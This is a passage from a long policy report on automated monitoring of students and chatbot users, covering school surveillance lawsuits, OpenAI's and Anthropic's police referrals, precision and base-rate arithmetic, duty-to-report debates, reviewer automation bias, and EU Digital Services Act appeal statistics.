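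Nine current and former students, including student journalists, sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025 over the monitoring itself. They sued under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fourth, which bars unreasonable searches. According to Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, administrators had agreed to exempt student journalists from the software to protect their confidential material, but the students allege that the district never kept that agreement. The district replied that students had no reasonable expectation of privacy on school platforms and that monitoring them was lawful and kept them safe.

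The district also asked the court to dismiss parts of the case because it had stopped using Gaggle. Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reported that the district did not mention it had switched to ManagedMethods, a similar product. In the spring of 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the switch did not end the case, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She dismissed the claims of students who had graduated and the claims against the school board and two administrators, but kept the constitutional claims against the district.

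When student journalists requested records about the change of software, the district delayed for months and tried to charge them almost $13,000. Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith and in July ordered it to pay about $113,000 towards their legal costs, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* reports. In Texas, the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, has also had to sue a school district for information about its monitoring, according to the institute's *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

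Another dispute is over how far a school's authority extends. In *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, a school punished a student over an email draft written off campus (Dunn, 2026, *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*). The constitutional claims in Lawrence are due to go before a jury in January 2027.

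## What happens when flagged words reach the police?

When a school calls the police about a student's message, someone there knows the student, but an AI company that reports a user may know little beyond what the user typed. The officers who receive the report have to decide how seriously to take it, usually without knowing how many users wrote similar things and went unreported.

### How OpenAI decides whom to report

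In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI says that automated systems scan users' messages and behaviour with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (a way of recognising copies of known files). Trained reviewers then examine what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. A reviewer may dismiss the flag, decide that the user has broken the rules, or send the case up for closer review.

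Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get closer review. Investigators rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user does not need to have named a target, a weapon and a time.

Most cases have milder outcomes. When OpenAI bans a user for violence, it usually tells no one else, and the user can appeal. ChatGPT directs people who may harm themselves to local crisis services. If a teenager with a linked account seems to be in acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents without showing them the conversation.

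Separate tests for bans and referrals fit the earlier argument that harsher responses need higher thresholds. But OpenAI has not said how likely violence must be to count as "credible", so one reviewer could take it to mean a 5% chance and another a 60% chance, and both would be following the policy.

### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, injured about 25 and then killed herself in Tumbler Ridge, in western Canada, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over chats that described gun violence. Staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), which cites The Wall Street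 Journal's reporting. They decided against it, and the company only banned the account.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister later that month (O'Leary, 2026). The company had not found "credible and imminent planning", which it required at the time before going to the police. The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public.

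By then, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary wrote that the company had consulted mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago", and that under the resulting rules it would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. If the new rules took effect before the shooting, OpenAI could have used them to review accounts it had already banned, but O'Leary does not mention any such review. In the letter, OpenAI promises the Canadian police a direct contact at the company, better detection of returning users, and regular checks on the thresholds of its automated systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the community in April.

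### Was the old threshold too high?

A more sensitive classifier would not have helped in this case, because the software flagged the account and people later decided not to report it.

OpenAI missed an earlier attack at the first stage. In January 2025, a soldier from Colorado blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas, injuring seven bystanders. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) reports that five days earlier he asked ChatGPT about Tannerite, an explosive, including how much he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off. He also asked which phones he could activate without giving personal information. OpenAI found the messages only after the police identified him. None of those questions is a threat, and target shooters have innocent reasons to ask some of them, so a classifier looking for violent language would probably miss them all.

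Whether the reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case demanded too much depends on how many other accounts looked just as worrying to them in June 2025. O'Leary doesn't give that number. The next table shows what would have happened if OpenAI had reported every similar account and exactly one belonged to a future attacker.

| Similar accounts | Other people reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 5% |
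| 1,000 | 999 | 0.1% |
| 20,000 | 19,999 | 0.005% |

Most people would want the police to know about all the similar accounts if there were 20 of them, but if there were 20,000, the same policy would send officers to the homes of nearly 20,000 people who were never going to attack anyone. The chats that look like an obvious warning today would read the same however many similar accounts there were.

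OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account is not conclusive either, because everyone who drafted or read the letter knew how the case had ended. A fairer test would give reviewers a mixed batch of old cases without telling them what the users later did. The company could then count how many people it would refer to the police under the new criteria and check whether the attacker was among them.

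Requiring a threat to be "imminent" can miss someone who is dangerous for months before choosing a date. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may well have been right that nothing was about to happen in June. The requirement probably comes partly from American law, which allows a company to give the authorities a user's messages without a warrant in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. That exception suits a threat to shoot someone tonight much better than a slowly growing obsession.

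The police also had information that OpenAI lacked. Officers had been to the family's home after the attacker started a fire while on drugs, according to TechCrunch. She had also built a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall, and she had posted about guns on Reddit.

Suppose one in 2,000 accounts like hers belongs to a future attacker, and a police record like hers is 20 times as common among attackers as among the other users. Someone who knew about both her account and her record would put the probability that she was a future attacker at about 1%. That is far too low for an arrest, but high enough to justify talking with the family and asking about guns in the house. Neither OpenAI nor the police could make this calculation alone, which is the best argument for having referred the account.

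A visit in June might not have prevented the shooting in February, since the police already knew that the attacker was unstable.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI disclosed on October 30, 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave almost no detail with this figure.

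ChatGPT has "hundreds of millions of users", in O'Leary's words. If the number is 500 million, OpenAI reported about one user in 2.5 million during the quarter. If all 200 referrals were wrong, precision would be zero, but the false positive rate would still be only 0.00004% of users.

The number of referrals is also small compared with the amount of violence expected among so many users. If one user in 100,000 kills or seriously injures somebody in a year, 500 million users would include about 1,250 such people per quarter. Two hundred referrals would reach only 16% of them, even if every referral were correct. Many of the others would never have mentioned their plans to a chatbot, so the gap doesn't measure OpenAI's failures. But the company could be both reporting too many harmless people and missing most of the dangerous ones.

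To tell, outsiders would need figures that Rijo found missing from the announcement:

- how many users and conversations the referrals came from
- which countries and agencies received them
- how many concerned threats to particular people, and how many concerned broader plots
- how many led to arrests or charges
- how the total compares with earlier quarters

They would also need to know how many flags the reviewers dismissed, how many referrals the police found to be baseless, and how many users committed violence without being referred. Arrests are a poor substitute for the police's findings, because officers may arrest someone because of the referral itself. If the police arrested 100 of the 200 people and later released 80 as harmless, the arrest rate would be 50%, but precision would be at most 60% and possibly much lower, depending on how many of the 100 people never arrested were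 also harmless.

OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and links to two news stories, one from Brazil and one about cyberstalking in Florida. The company picked these two cases out of more than 200, so they cannot show how the others turned out. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, beginning in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates or referrals by country.

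Police forces could publish the missing outcomes themselves, as Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office does for reports of suspected child sexual abuse material. Online platforms send this material to an American clearing house, which passes the German cases to the office. In 2024, the office received about 205,700 of these reports and judged 48% of them not criminal under German law, which gives a precision of about 52%.

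The figure does not apply to threats. An officer can usually decide whether an image is illegal by looking at it. To judge a report about planned violence, the officer has to predict what someone will do. But OpenAI's experts closely examine a few hundred cases, while the platforms send German police hundreds of thousands of reports. OpenAI's referrals could therefore be more or less precise than the platforms'.

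### Plans, jokes and diaries

For almost two months, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer wrote to ChatGPT about killing. BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* (2026) quotes a message in which he said he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, but the person refused because the son was a child. OpenAI informed the FBI, which informed Brazil. State police arrested the farmer on June 19, three days after the Justice Ministry's cybercrime unit alerted them. They believed he intended to kill the eight-year-old by June 20, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries the BBC's report in Ukrainian.

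Officers searching the farmer's home found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope with a noose. The head of the state's cybercrime police said this confirmed everything the platform had reported. The noose supports the part of the report about suicide, but it is much weaker evidence of a plan to kill his son, which the farmer denies. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies, Rijo reports. The replies could matter a great deal, because a line about hiring a killer reads differently if the chatbot has just asked for the next scene of a story.

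The farmer spent 54 days in detention before his release on August 13. *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (Demirel, 2026) attributes the release to delays in the investigation, so his release did not clear him. In September, prosecutors had still not charged him, and the police were waiting for tests on what they had seized. He must wear an electronic tag and may not contact his son or the boy's mother.

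OpenAI links to this Brazilian case as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. The referral may have saved a child with a day to spare if the police are right, but if the lawyer is right, a man lost nearly two months of his life over a fantasy. The case can't be counted as a true or false positive until the investigation ends.

The arrest and the 54 days also need separate justifications. Because a killing was possibly one day away, the police needed little certainty to keep the father away from the boy for a night. The tag and the contact ban now protect the boy with much less harm to his father, and a court could perhaps have ordered them weeks earlier.

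Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported two users to the police in about six weeks. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises both cases from news reports. In the first, a man told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and he named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic contacted San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, according to the police report, which the San Francisco Standard obtained. The company also banned him. He told the newspaper he had been joking, and as of September 4 the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

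A company spokesperson told the Standard that this was the safeguards process "working as intended". But if the man had been serious, he would have had more than three days to act before the police heard about him. Anthropic was also judging a threat against itself. Any threatened business may call the police, and AI executives do face real danger. Days after the messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed. But reviewers will probably need less certainty to report a threat to their own colleagues than a threat to strangers.

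In the second case, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude at 5:10 on a Saturday morning that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company reported her, according to the arrest report that Gizmodo and The Next Web describe. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff says she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

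A guilty person could use either excuse, so neither is strong evidence of innocence. But the diary explanation raises a legal difficulty that does not arise with threats sent to people. *Counterman* requires at least recklessness about how others will take the words, and a woman who believes nobody will ever read hers is not reckless in that sense. As more people learn that companies monitor chats and call the police, that belief will become harder to claim, but people with dark thoughts may also stop writing them down.

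Research on attackers is of limited help in judging threats typed to a chatbot, because most of the leakage that Peterson and colleagues counted was face to face. Some people may be franker with a chatbot than with any friend, while others use it to write fiction or see how it reacts. Nobody has published the share of users who type a threat to a chatbot and then carry it out.

The case for referral is stronger for another man in Florida, a 25-year-old former financial analyst who told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. His plan included places she often went. OpenAI reported him, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. His sentence does not prove that he would have killed her, but his messages identified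 a victim, a deadline and locations, which give the police details to check and a person to protect. OpenAI's newer criteria do not require such details, so the company will probably refer more cases with weaker evidence than his.

### Too many chats for the reviewers

OpenAI seems to have had few people to make careful decisions, which take time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. One member felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

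If the software flags one in 1,000 of 500 million users each month, reviewers have 500,000 accounts to check. At five minutes per account, that would take about 42,000 hours, enough to keep about 260 people busy full time. A team of twenty would have about 23 seconds per account, so it would have to skip most of the flags or use other software to choose which ones to read.

What the company finds also depends on what it looks for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company did not see how many disturbing conversations its users were having. A rise in referrals since then could reflect more searching, looser criteria or an increase in dangerous users, and we cannot tell which from the total alone.

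Stronger privacy may make human review harder. In a post about its legal dispute with The New York Times, OpenAI says it plans to encrypt messages so that even the company cannot read them. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as plans to harm others, might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". Most users would gain much more privacy. But software would choose everything the reviewers see, and if it forwarded only the alarming passage, they might not be able to read the harmless conversation around it.

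### From a post to an arrest

Social media companies were reporting users to the police before AI companies were. In Florida, a teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story that only her chosen friends could see. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and the police arrested her at school within hours, her lawyer told Lurye. A response that fast could save lives in a real emergency, but it leaves almost no time to ask her friends what she meant.

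*Schools Are Deploying Massive Digital Surveillance Systems. The Results Are Alarming* (Herold, 2019) describes another Snapchat case involving school monitoring, in Grand Rapids, Michigan. In December 2018, a 15-year-old posted threatening messages and then emailed friends about them through the school network. Gaggle flagged the emails, the district called the police, and officers arrested the student before the next school day. The school later expelled the student.

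Local news outlets reported a thwarted school shooting. But when Herold asked the district's safety director, Larry Johnson, whether there had been a credible plan, Johnson said the student "took it as a joke" and that the criminal justice system "gets the opportunity to determine what is serious". The company had left the judgment to the school, which left it to the police and the courts. The student was arrested before a court could consider whether the threat was serious.

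Some schools and universities have paid for software that scans public posts by anyone in the area. One vendor, Social Sentinel, claimed thousands of American schools as clients in 2019. Over eight months, it sent nearly 140 alerts to officials in the 12,300-student school district of Brazosport, Texas, including the district's police chief. One alert concerned a 31-year-old comic book artist who had tweeted "I would die for you" about her cats. Others concerned a women's basketball "shooting clinic", a credit score that was "shooting up", and a school's own notice of a lockdown drill.

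Current language models would be unlikely to mistake a credit score for a shooting, so these examples are better evidence about software from 2019 than about today's. But the models would still have trouble with words whose meaning depends on facts outside the text. In Washington state, Gaggle flagged one student's message to another, "Tomorrow it will all be over", and the Evergreen school district sent police to the family's home in the middle of the night. The student was talking about a breakup, which no reader could have known from that sentence alone.

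Gary Margolis, Social Sentinel's chief executive, thought it was unfair to focus on the false positives. He pointed to a college student who had threatened on Twitter to shoot his professor for scheduling an early exam. Police arrested the student, who said he had meant no harm. Margolis counted this as a success, although the outcome is just as consistent with the tweet having been an angry joke.

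The harm from a false flag depends on the official who receives it, and the person who wrote the post cannot know who that will be. Margolis saw no harm in a false alarm that nobody acts on, and when his software flagged a recent graduate's tweet about shooting her first bird, the Brazosport officials apparently did nothing. His point would hold if officials reliably ignored such alerts, but a New Jersey district suspended two students for sharing Snapchat pictures of legally owned guns from a weekend at a shooting range, according to Herold.

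### When the government searches for opinions

American immigration authorities have extended this kind of monitoring to political opinions. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department was starting to use AI to search the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas or other groups the United States lists as terrorist. Students identified this way may lose their visas and face deportation.

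The calculation for rare threats applies here too. Suppose 100 of 100,000 students support such a group, and the software catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags about 1,090 students, and about 92% of them are innocent. Many of the innocent students would be flagged because they criticised a war, shared a news report or quoted a slogan to object to it, using words the software searches for.

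In September 2025, federal judge William Young ruled in *AAUP v. Rubio* that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizen students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. Young held that non-citizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens. The ruling is not a finding about AI, since trial evidence showed that officials had taken many of the names from Canary Mission, a website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists. Its reasoning still matters for classifiers because it does not depend on mistakes, so even software that identified every holder of a lawful opinion without error would help the government violate more people's rights.

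One of the people affected was Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an opinion article in the student newspaper. She spent about six weeks in detention before a federal judge ordered her release. Courts can correct such a decision, but only after the person has spent weeks in detention, and other students may decide that writing similar articles is unsafe.

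### Should companies have a legal duty to report?

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves which threats to report. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers met OpenAI and asked for, among other things, a direct contact for the country's police. O'Leary replied by proposing that the company and the government keep strengthening the referral criteria together, report openly on how OpenAI works with the police, and develop best practices with the rest of the industry. These commitments are voluntary, and a company could drop them when attention moves elsewhere. A law could require every AI company to report certain threats and could punish those that don't.

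Consistency is a good argument for a legal duty to report. A user's chance of a police visit now depends on which chatbot he uses and who reviews the flag. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how fast, or at what threshold. A law could set one public standard, which legislators would have to defend and courts could interpret. It could also require companies to publish the figures missing from OpenAI's announcement. And it would make it harder for a company to avoid reporting customers in order to protect its business.

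Companies must already report child sexual abuse material, but that duty is a poor model for threats. The material is illegal in itself, and hash-matching can recognise copies of known images with very few errors. A law on threats would require companies to report people for what they might do later.

The main danger is over-reporting. If a company faces a penalty for every threat it fails to report and none for a false report, its safest course is to report nearly everything. Suppose a company reports 200 users to the police in a quarter, and 60 of those reports are well founded. Under a strict duty to report threats, it reports 5,000 users, and 100 of those reports are well founded. The police learn of 40 more dangerous people, but they also have to investigate 4,760 more harmless ones, or 119 for each additional real case. Precision falls from 30% to 2%, low enough for officers to stop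 taking the reports seriously.

A legislature could reduce this risk by protecting companies that carefully decide not to report, or by penalising reckless reports as well as reckless failures to report. It could also have a specialised unit check reports before local officers act on them. The Brazilian case passed through two national agencies before reaching the state police, and the arrest still came three days after the last handover. All these measures require reviewers who have time to read the conversations, so requiring companies to employ enough of them might achieve more than requiring companies to report.

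A duty to monitor would go further than a duty to report what a company happens to find. In the United States, it might weaken prosecutions. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own initiative. If a law forced companies to search every conversation, defendants could argue that the companies were searching on the government's behalf and ask courts to exclude the evidence.

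It also matters which government receives the reports. ChatGPT has users in countries where criticism of the ruler counts as a threat to public order. If Canada can require reports of planned shootings, other governments can pass similar laws that define a threat more broadly. The American visa cases suggest that democracies can do this too. Limiting the definition to killing and serious injury would help within one country but would not bind any other.

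### The comparison with therapists

Many people compare the proposed duty to the one therapists have, which goes back to the *Tarasoff* case. In 1969, a patient at the University of California told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily identify. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the patient, thought he seemed rational and released him. About two months later, he killed the woman. Nobody had warned her or her parents. In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens.

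The police had received a report in this case, which is often cited in favour of reporting threats to them, but nobody warned the victim or kept watch on the patient after the officers left. A law that only required AI companies to notify the police would repeat the step that failed in 1969. If a user names a particular person, as the former analyst in Florida did, somebody also has to make sure that person is safe.

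A therapist has usually spent hours with the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and sees a few dozen people, who each came with some kind of problem. OpenAI's reviewers can't question the user, and they look for attackers among hundreds of millions of people. The same sentence is therefore much stronger evidence when a worried therapist reports it than when a classifier flags it. Many states also limit the therapist's duty to threats against an identifiable victim. Under that rule, a company would not have to report someone who wrote about gun violence without naming a target.

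A therapist also has more ways to respond, such as seeing the patient more often or involving the family. OpenAI has been adding milder responses too. In April 2026, it announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact, whom the company can notify if the user may need support. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone keeps fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

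The company still bans people under its "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist violence, and it can then no longer see what they write unless it detects a new account. A therapist who dropped every patient with violent thoughts would lose the chance to notice when the thoughts became a plan. But an AI company that keeps serving someone it considers dangerous would find that hard to defend if the person then attacked. A ban may be the right choice when the chatbot is helping with the plan, but when the user is only confiding in it, a ban may remove the only place where anyone would have seen a warning.

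Edwards found that mandatory duties to warn raised homicide rates, which suggests that homicides could also rise if users learned that frank conversations may be reported to the police. People who want to talk about violent thoughts can move to an open-weight model on their own computer, which no company monitors. Those who plan an attack carefully have the strongest reason to switch, while people who are impulsive, joking or writing a diary are more likely to stay. A strict duty could therefore lower the base rate of attackers among the users companies can still monitor, which would lower the precision of the companies' reports.

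## Do human reviewers and appeals correct the mistakes?

Companies that sanction people over flagged text usually have a person check the more serious flags before acting, and let the user appeal afterwards. The earlier calculation in which one review cleared 950 of 1,000 innocent people assumed that the reviewer's errors were independent of the classifier's. Experiments on how people work with software give reason to doubt that assumption.

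### Deferring to the software

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow incorrect advice and to overlook problems the machine did not point out. A reviewer with this bias may confirm a false flag on a message she would not have flagged herself.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which trained flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also describes an experiment in which seeing risk scores did not make people's decisions more accurate, because they anchored on the number. In some conditions, the scores widened the racial disparity in the decisions. If moderators react the same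 way, a reviewer who sees a score of 0.95 next to a harmless sentence in African American English will partly adopt the classifier's mistake about the dialect.

People also defer more when disagreeing takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. When participants had to correct the errors they found, they accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. A platform would create the same incentive if it made reviewers justify in writing why they dismissed a flag but not why they confirmed one.

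Professionals may do better than these online volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, and under similar conditions the studies that did find the bias had much weaker evidence of it. Deference can also fade, as it did among Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits, according to a 2018 study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. OpenAI's experts on a difficult case may therefore resist automation bias much better than a moderator who has a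 few seconds per flag.

Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, as *Trusting the Tool* notes. Showing them an explanation is a less dependable remedy. Explanations can make people rely on the machine more, and they help when checking them is easier than doing the whole task alone. The same applies to the reasoning that guard models write out. A reviewer can check "the user named a victim" by reading the chat, but she can't check "the tone suggests real intent" the same way, so that explanation gives her a reason to agree without helping her find a mistake.

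### Rare cases in a long queue

Reviewers also drift towards whichever answer is usually right, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that when real cases are rare, people answer "no" more often and miss more of them, and that the pattern reverses when real cases are common. Practice does not necessarily remove the effect. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a 2013 paper by Wolfe and colleagues on newly trained airport screeners, whose title includes the words "trained observers miss rare targets, too". Averaging several reviewers' answers does not remove the effect either, because they all lean the same way.

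Whom the effect harms depends on which cases are rare in the queue. In a threat queue with nine attackers among 1,009 people, it makes a reviewer more likely to dismiss a flag against an attacker. Real attacks can be far rarer than that. At one large computer security centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). But in a queue where nine in ten flags are right, roughly the precision Meta reports for its removals, innocent users are the rare cases, so a reviewer is more likely to confirm the flags against them.

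An operator can change the mix of cases reviewers see by adding test cases with known answers, as *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* did with images of blood cells. Adding known threats to a threat queue might help reviewers catch attackers, but it would probably also make them more likely to confirm false flags. That trade-off could be worthwhile if a confirmed flag leads to a talk with a counsellor, but much less so if it leads to a police visit.

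### Two reviewers, one sentence

Even an unbiased reviewer can't correct an error if the text she sees lacks the information she needs, as with the Washington student's message about a breakup.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1,000 people. In 700 cases the mistake is obvious from the flagged sentence, as when someone writes that their credit score is "shooting up". In the other 300, the sentence reads like a threat, and only the rest of the conversation shows that it isn't one. If a reviewer who sees only the sentence confirms 5% of the obvious mistakes and 90% of the others, 305 innocent people remain flagged.

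| Second reviewer | Innocent people left |
|---|---|
| What the company expects if the two reviewers' errors are independent | 93 |
| Sees the same sentence and makes the same kinds of error | 245 |
| Sees the whole conversation and clears 90% of the people left | about 30 |

The company expects 93 false flags to survive the second review because it assumes the second reviewer will wrongly confirm 30.5% of the remaining 305, the same rate as the first. But the first reviewer has already removed nearly all the easy cases, so most of the sentences the second reviewer sees would look like threats to anyone. Showing both reviewers the classifier's score would make their errors even more alike, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they are right. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement among people who saw the same machine suggestion can overstate the quality of their work.

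Raising the classifier's threshold can also make reviewers less effective. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained people checked matches made by face recognition software. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but at the strictest setting, the share that people caught was less than half of what it was at looser settings. The remaining false matches were presumably pairs of people who look alike. People's success also varied between algorithms with similar accuracy. The results may differ for text, but a company that changes its classifier or threshold should measure its reviewers' error rates again.

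### The right to contest a ban in Europe

Once a platform has imposed a sanction, the user's options depend heavily on where the user lives. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to reasons, to an internal complaint and to an outside ruling. The text published by the Council of the European Union sets out how each works:

- **Reasons.** By the time a restriction starts, the platform must tell the user which facts and which rule it relied on, and whether it used automated means.
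- **Internal complaint.** The user has at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, which the platform may not make "solely on the basis of automated means".
- **Outside dispute settlement.** The user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases. Its ruling does not bind the platform, but the platform must engage in good faith.

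The user can also go to court at any time. Small companies are exempt from the duties on complaints and outside disputes.

These rights cover restrictions on content, payments and accounts, but not reports to the police. The same law requires hosting companies to alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If a platform bans a user and reports them, the user can therefore demand reasons for the ban, but may not learn of the report until the police contact them.

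In the internal appeal route's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30% covers decisions about both posts and accounts, so it is not a reversal rate for bans.

Very few disputes go beyond a platform's internal complaint process. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds 14,989 outside disputes, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided.

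### Winning by default

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. It asks the platform for the disputed material and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision, which rules for the user without anyone having examined the user's conduct.

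Users had sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts by March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*, published in May 2026. More than 5,000 were within its remit, but it could review fewer than 150 of them because it didn't receive enough material for the rest. The table covers its decisions from April 2025 to March 2026.

| What the user disputed | Decisions after reviewing the material | Platform overturned after review | Default decisions |
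|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| A removed post | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| A harmful post left up | more than 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |

The figure of 5,000 default decisions on accounts is roughly the centre's total of 7,378 minus the other two rows. Combining default decisions with rulings on the merits would be misleading, because users would appear to win about 98% of their account disputes, although the centre sided with them in only 35% of those it could review. Maynard's figure that platforms lose 85.5% of outside disputes probably includes many default decisions too.

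The 35% comes only from cases where platforms supplied the material, so it may not be typical of the other 5,000 accounts either. Platforms may supply the material more often when they are confident of winning. The centre reports that platforms sometimes cannot find the content, and sometimes send only the short biography from the user's profile, which is of little use.

Even with a full file, the centre would not check every strike behind a ban, because it asks only for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Suppose a platform bans people after five strikes and one strike in ten is wrong. If the errors are independent and the centre confirms the last strike, there is still a 34% chance that at least one of the other four was a mistake, without which the user would still have the account.

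The centre does not take cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it would probably have had to turn away many of the people affected by Meta's ban waves.

Users who win a dispute may still get nothing. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports how often platforms ended up handling content as User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, recommended. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. In disputes over restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to supply the material, it based 66% of its decisions on missing information. Platforms may find such decisions easy to ignore, since they contain no finding that the platform was wrong. Some of the article's writers work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that such bodies are useful, but these figures do not make the system look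 good.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform bans 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and 30 win. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it wrongly banned those 30 people and rightly banned the other 70 who appealed. Nobody has checked the 900 people who did not appeal. If all 900 deserved their bans, the platform made 30 mistakes, and if none did, it made 930. A reversal rate of 30% is therefore compatible with an error rate among all bans anywhere from 3% to 93%.

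Some people don't appeal because they know they broke the rules, while others give up, miss the deadline or cannot find the form. The reversal rate therefore depends on who appeals as well as on how many bans were wrong, as two invented platforms illustrate.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| People banned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly banned | 40 | 200 |
| Appeals from wrongly banned people | 35 | 180 |
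| Appeals from rightly banned people | 15 | 720 |
| Reversal rate | 70% | 20% |

Platform B makes five times as many mistakes as Platform A, but its reversal rate is much lower because appealing there is so easy that almost everyone does it. A regulator who ranked platforms by reversal rate would investigate the wrong one. Platform A could also lower its rate by rejecting more valid appeals, without preventing any wrongful bans.

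The reversal rate is a risky guide to how often a platform makes mistakes, although Maynard calls it "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". In his figures for the second half of 2025, YouTube reversed its original decision in 9.6% of the complaints it ruled on, TikTok in 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN in 93.5%. SHEIN almost certainly did not get more than nine in ten of all its decisions wrong. The differences probably depend a lot on what each company removes and who complains.

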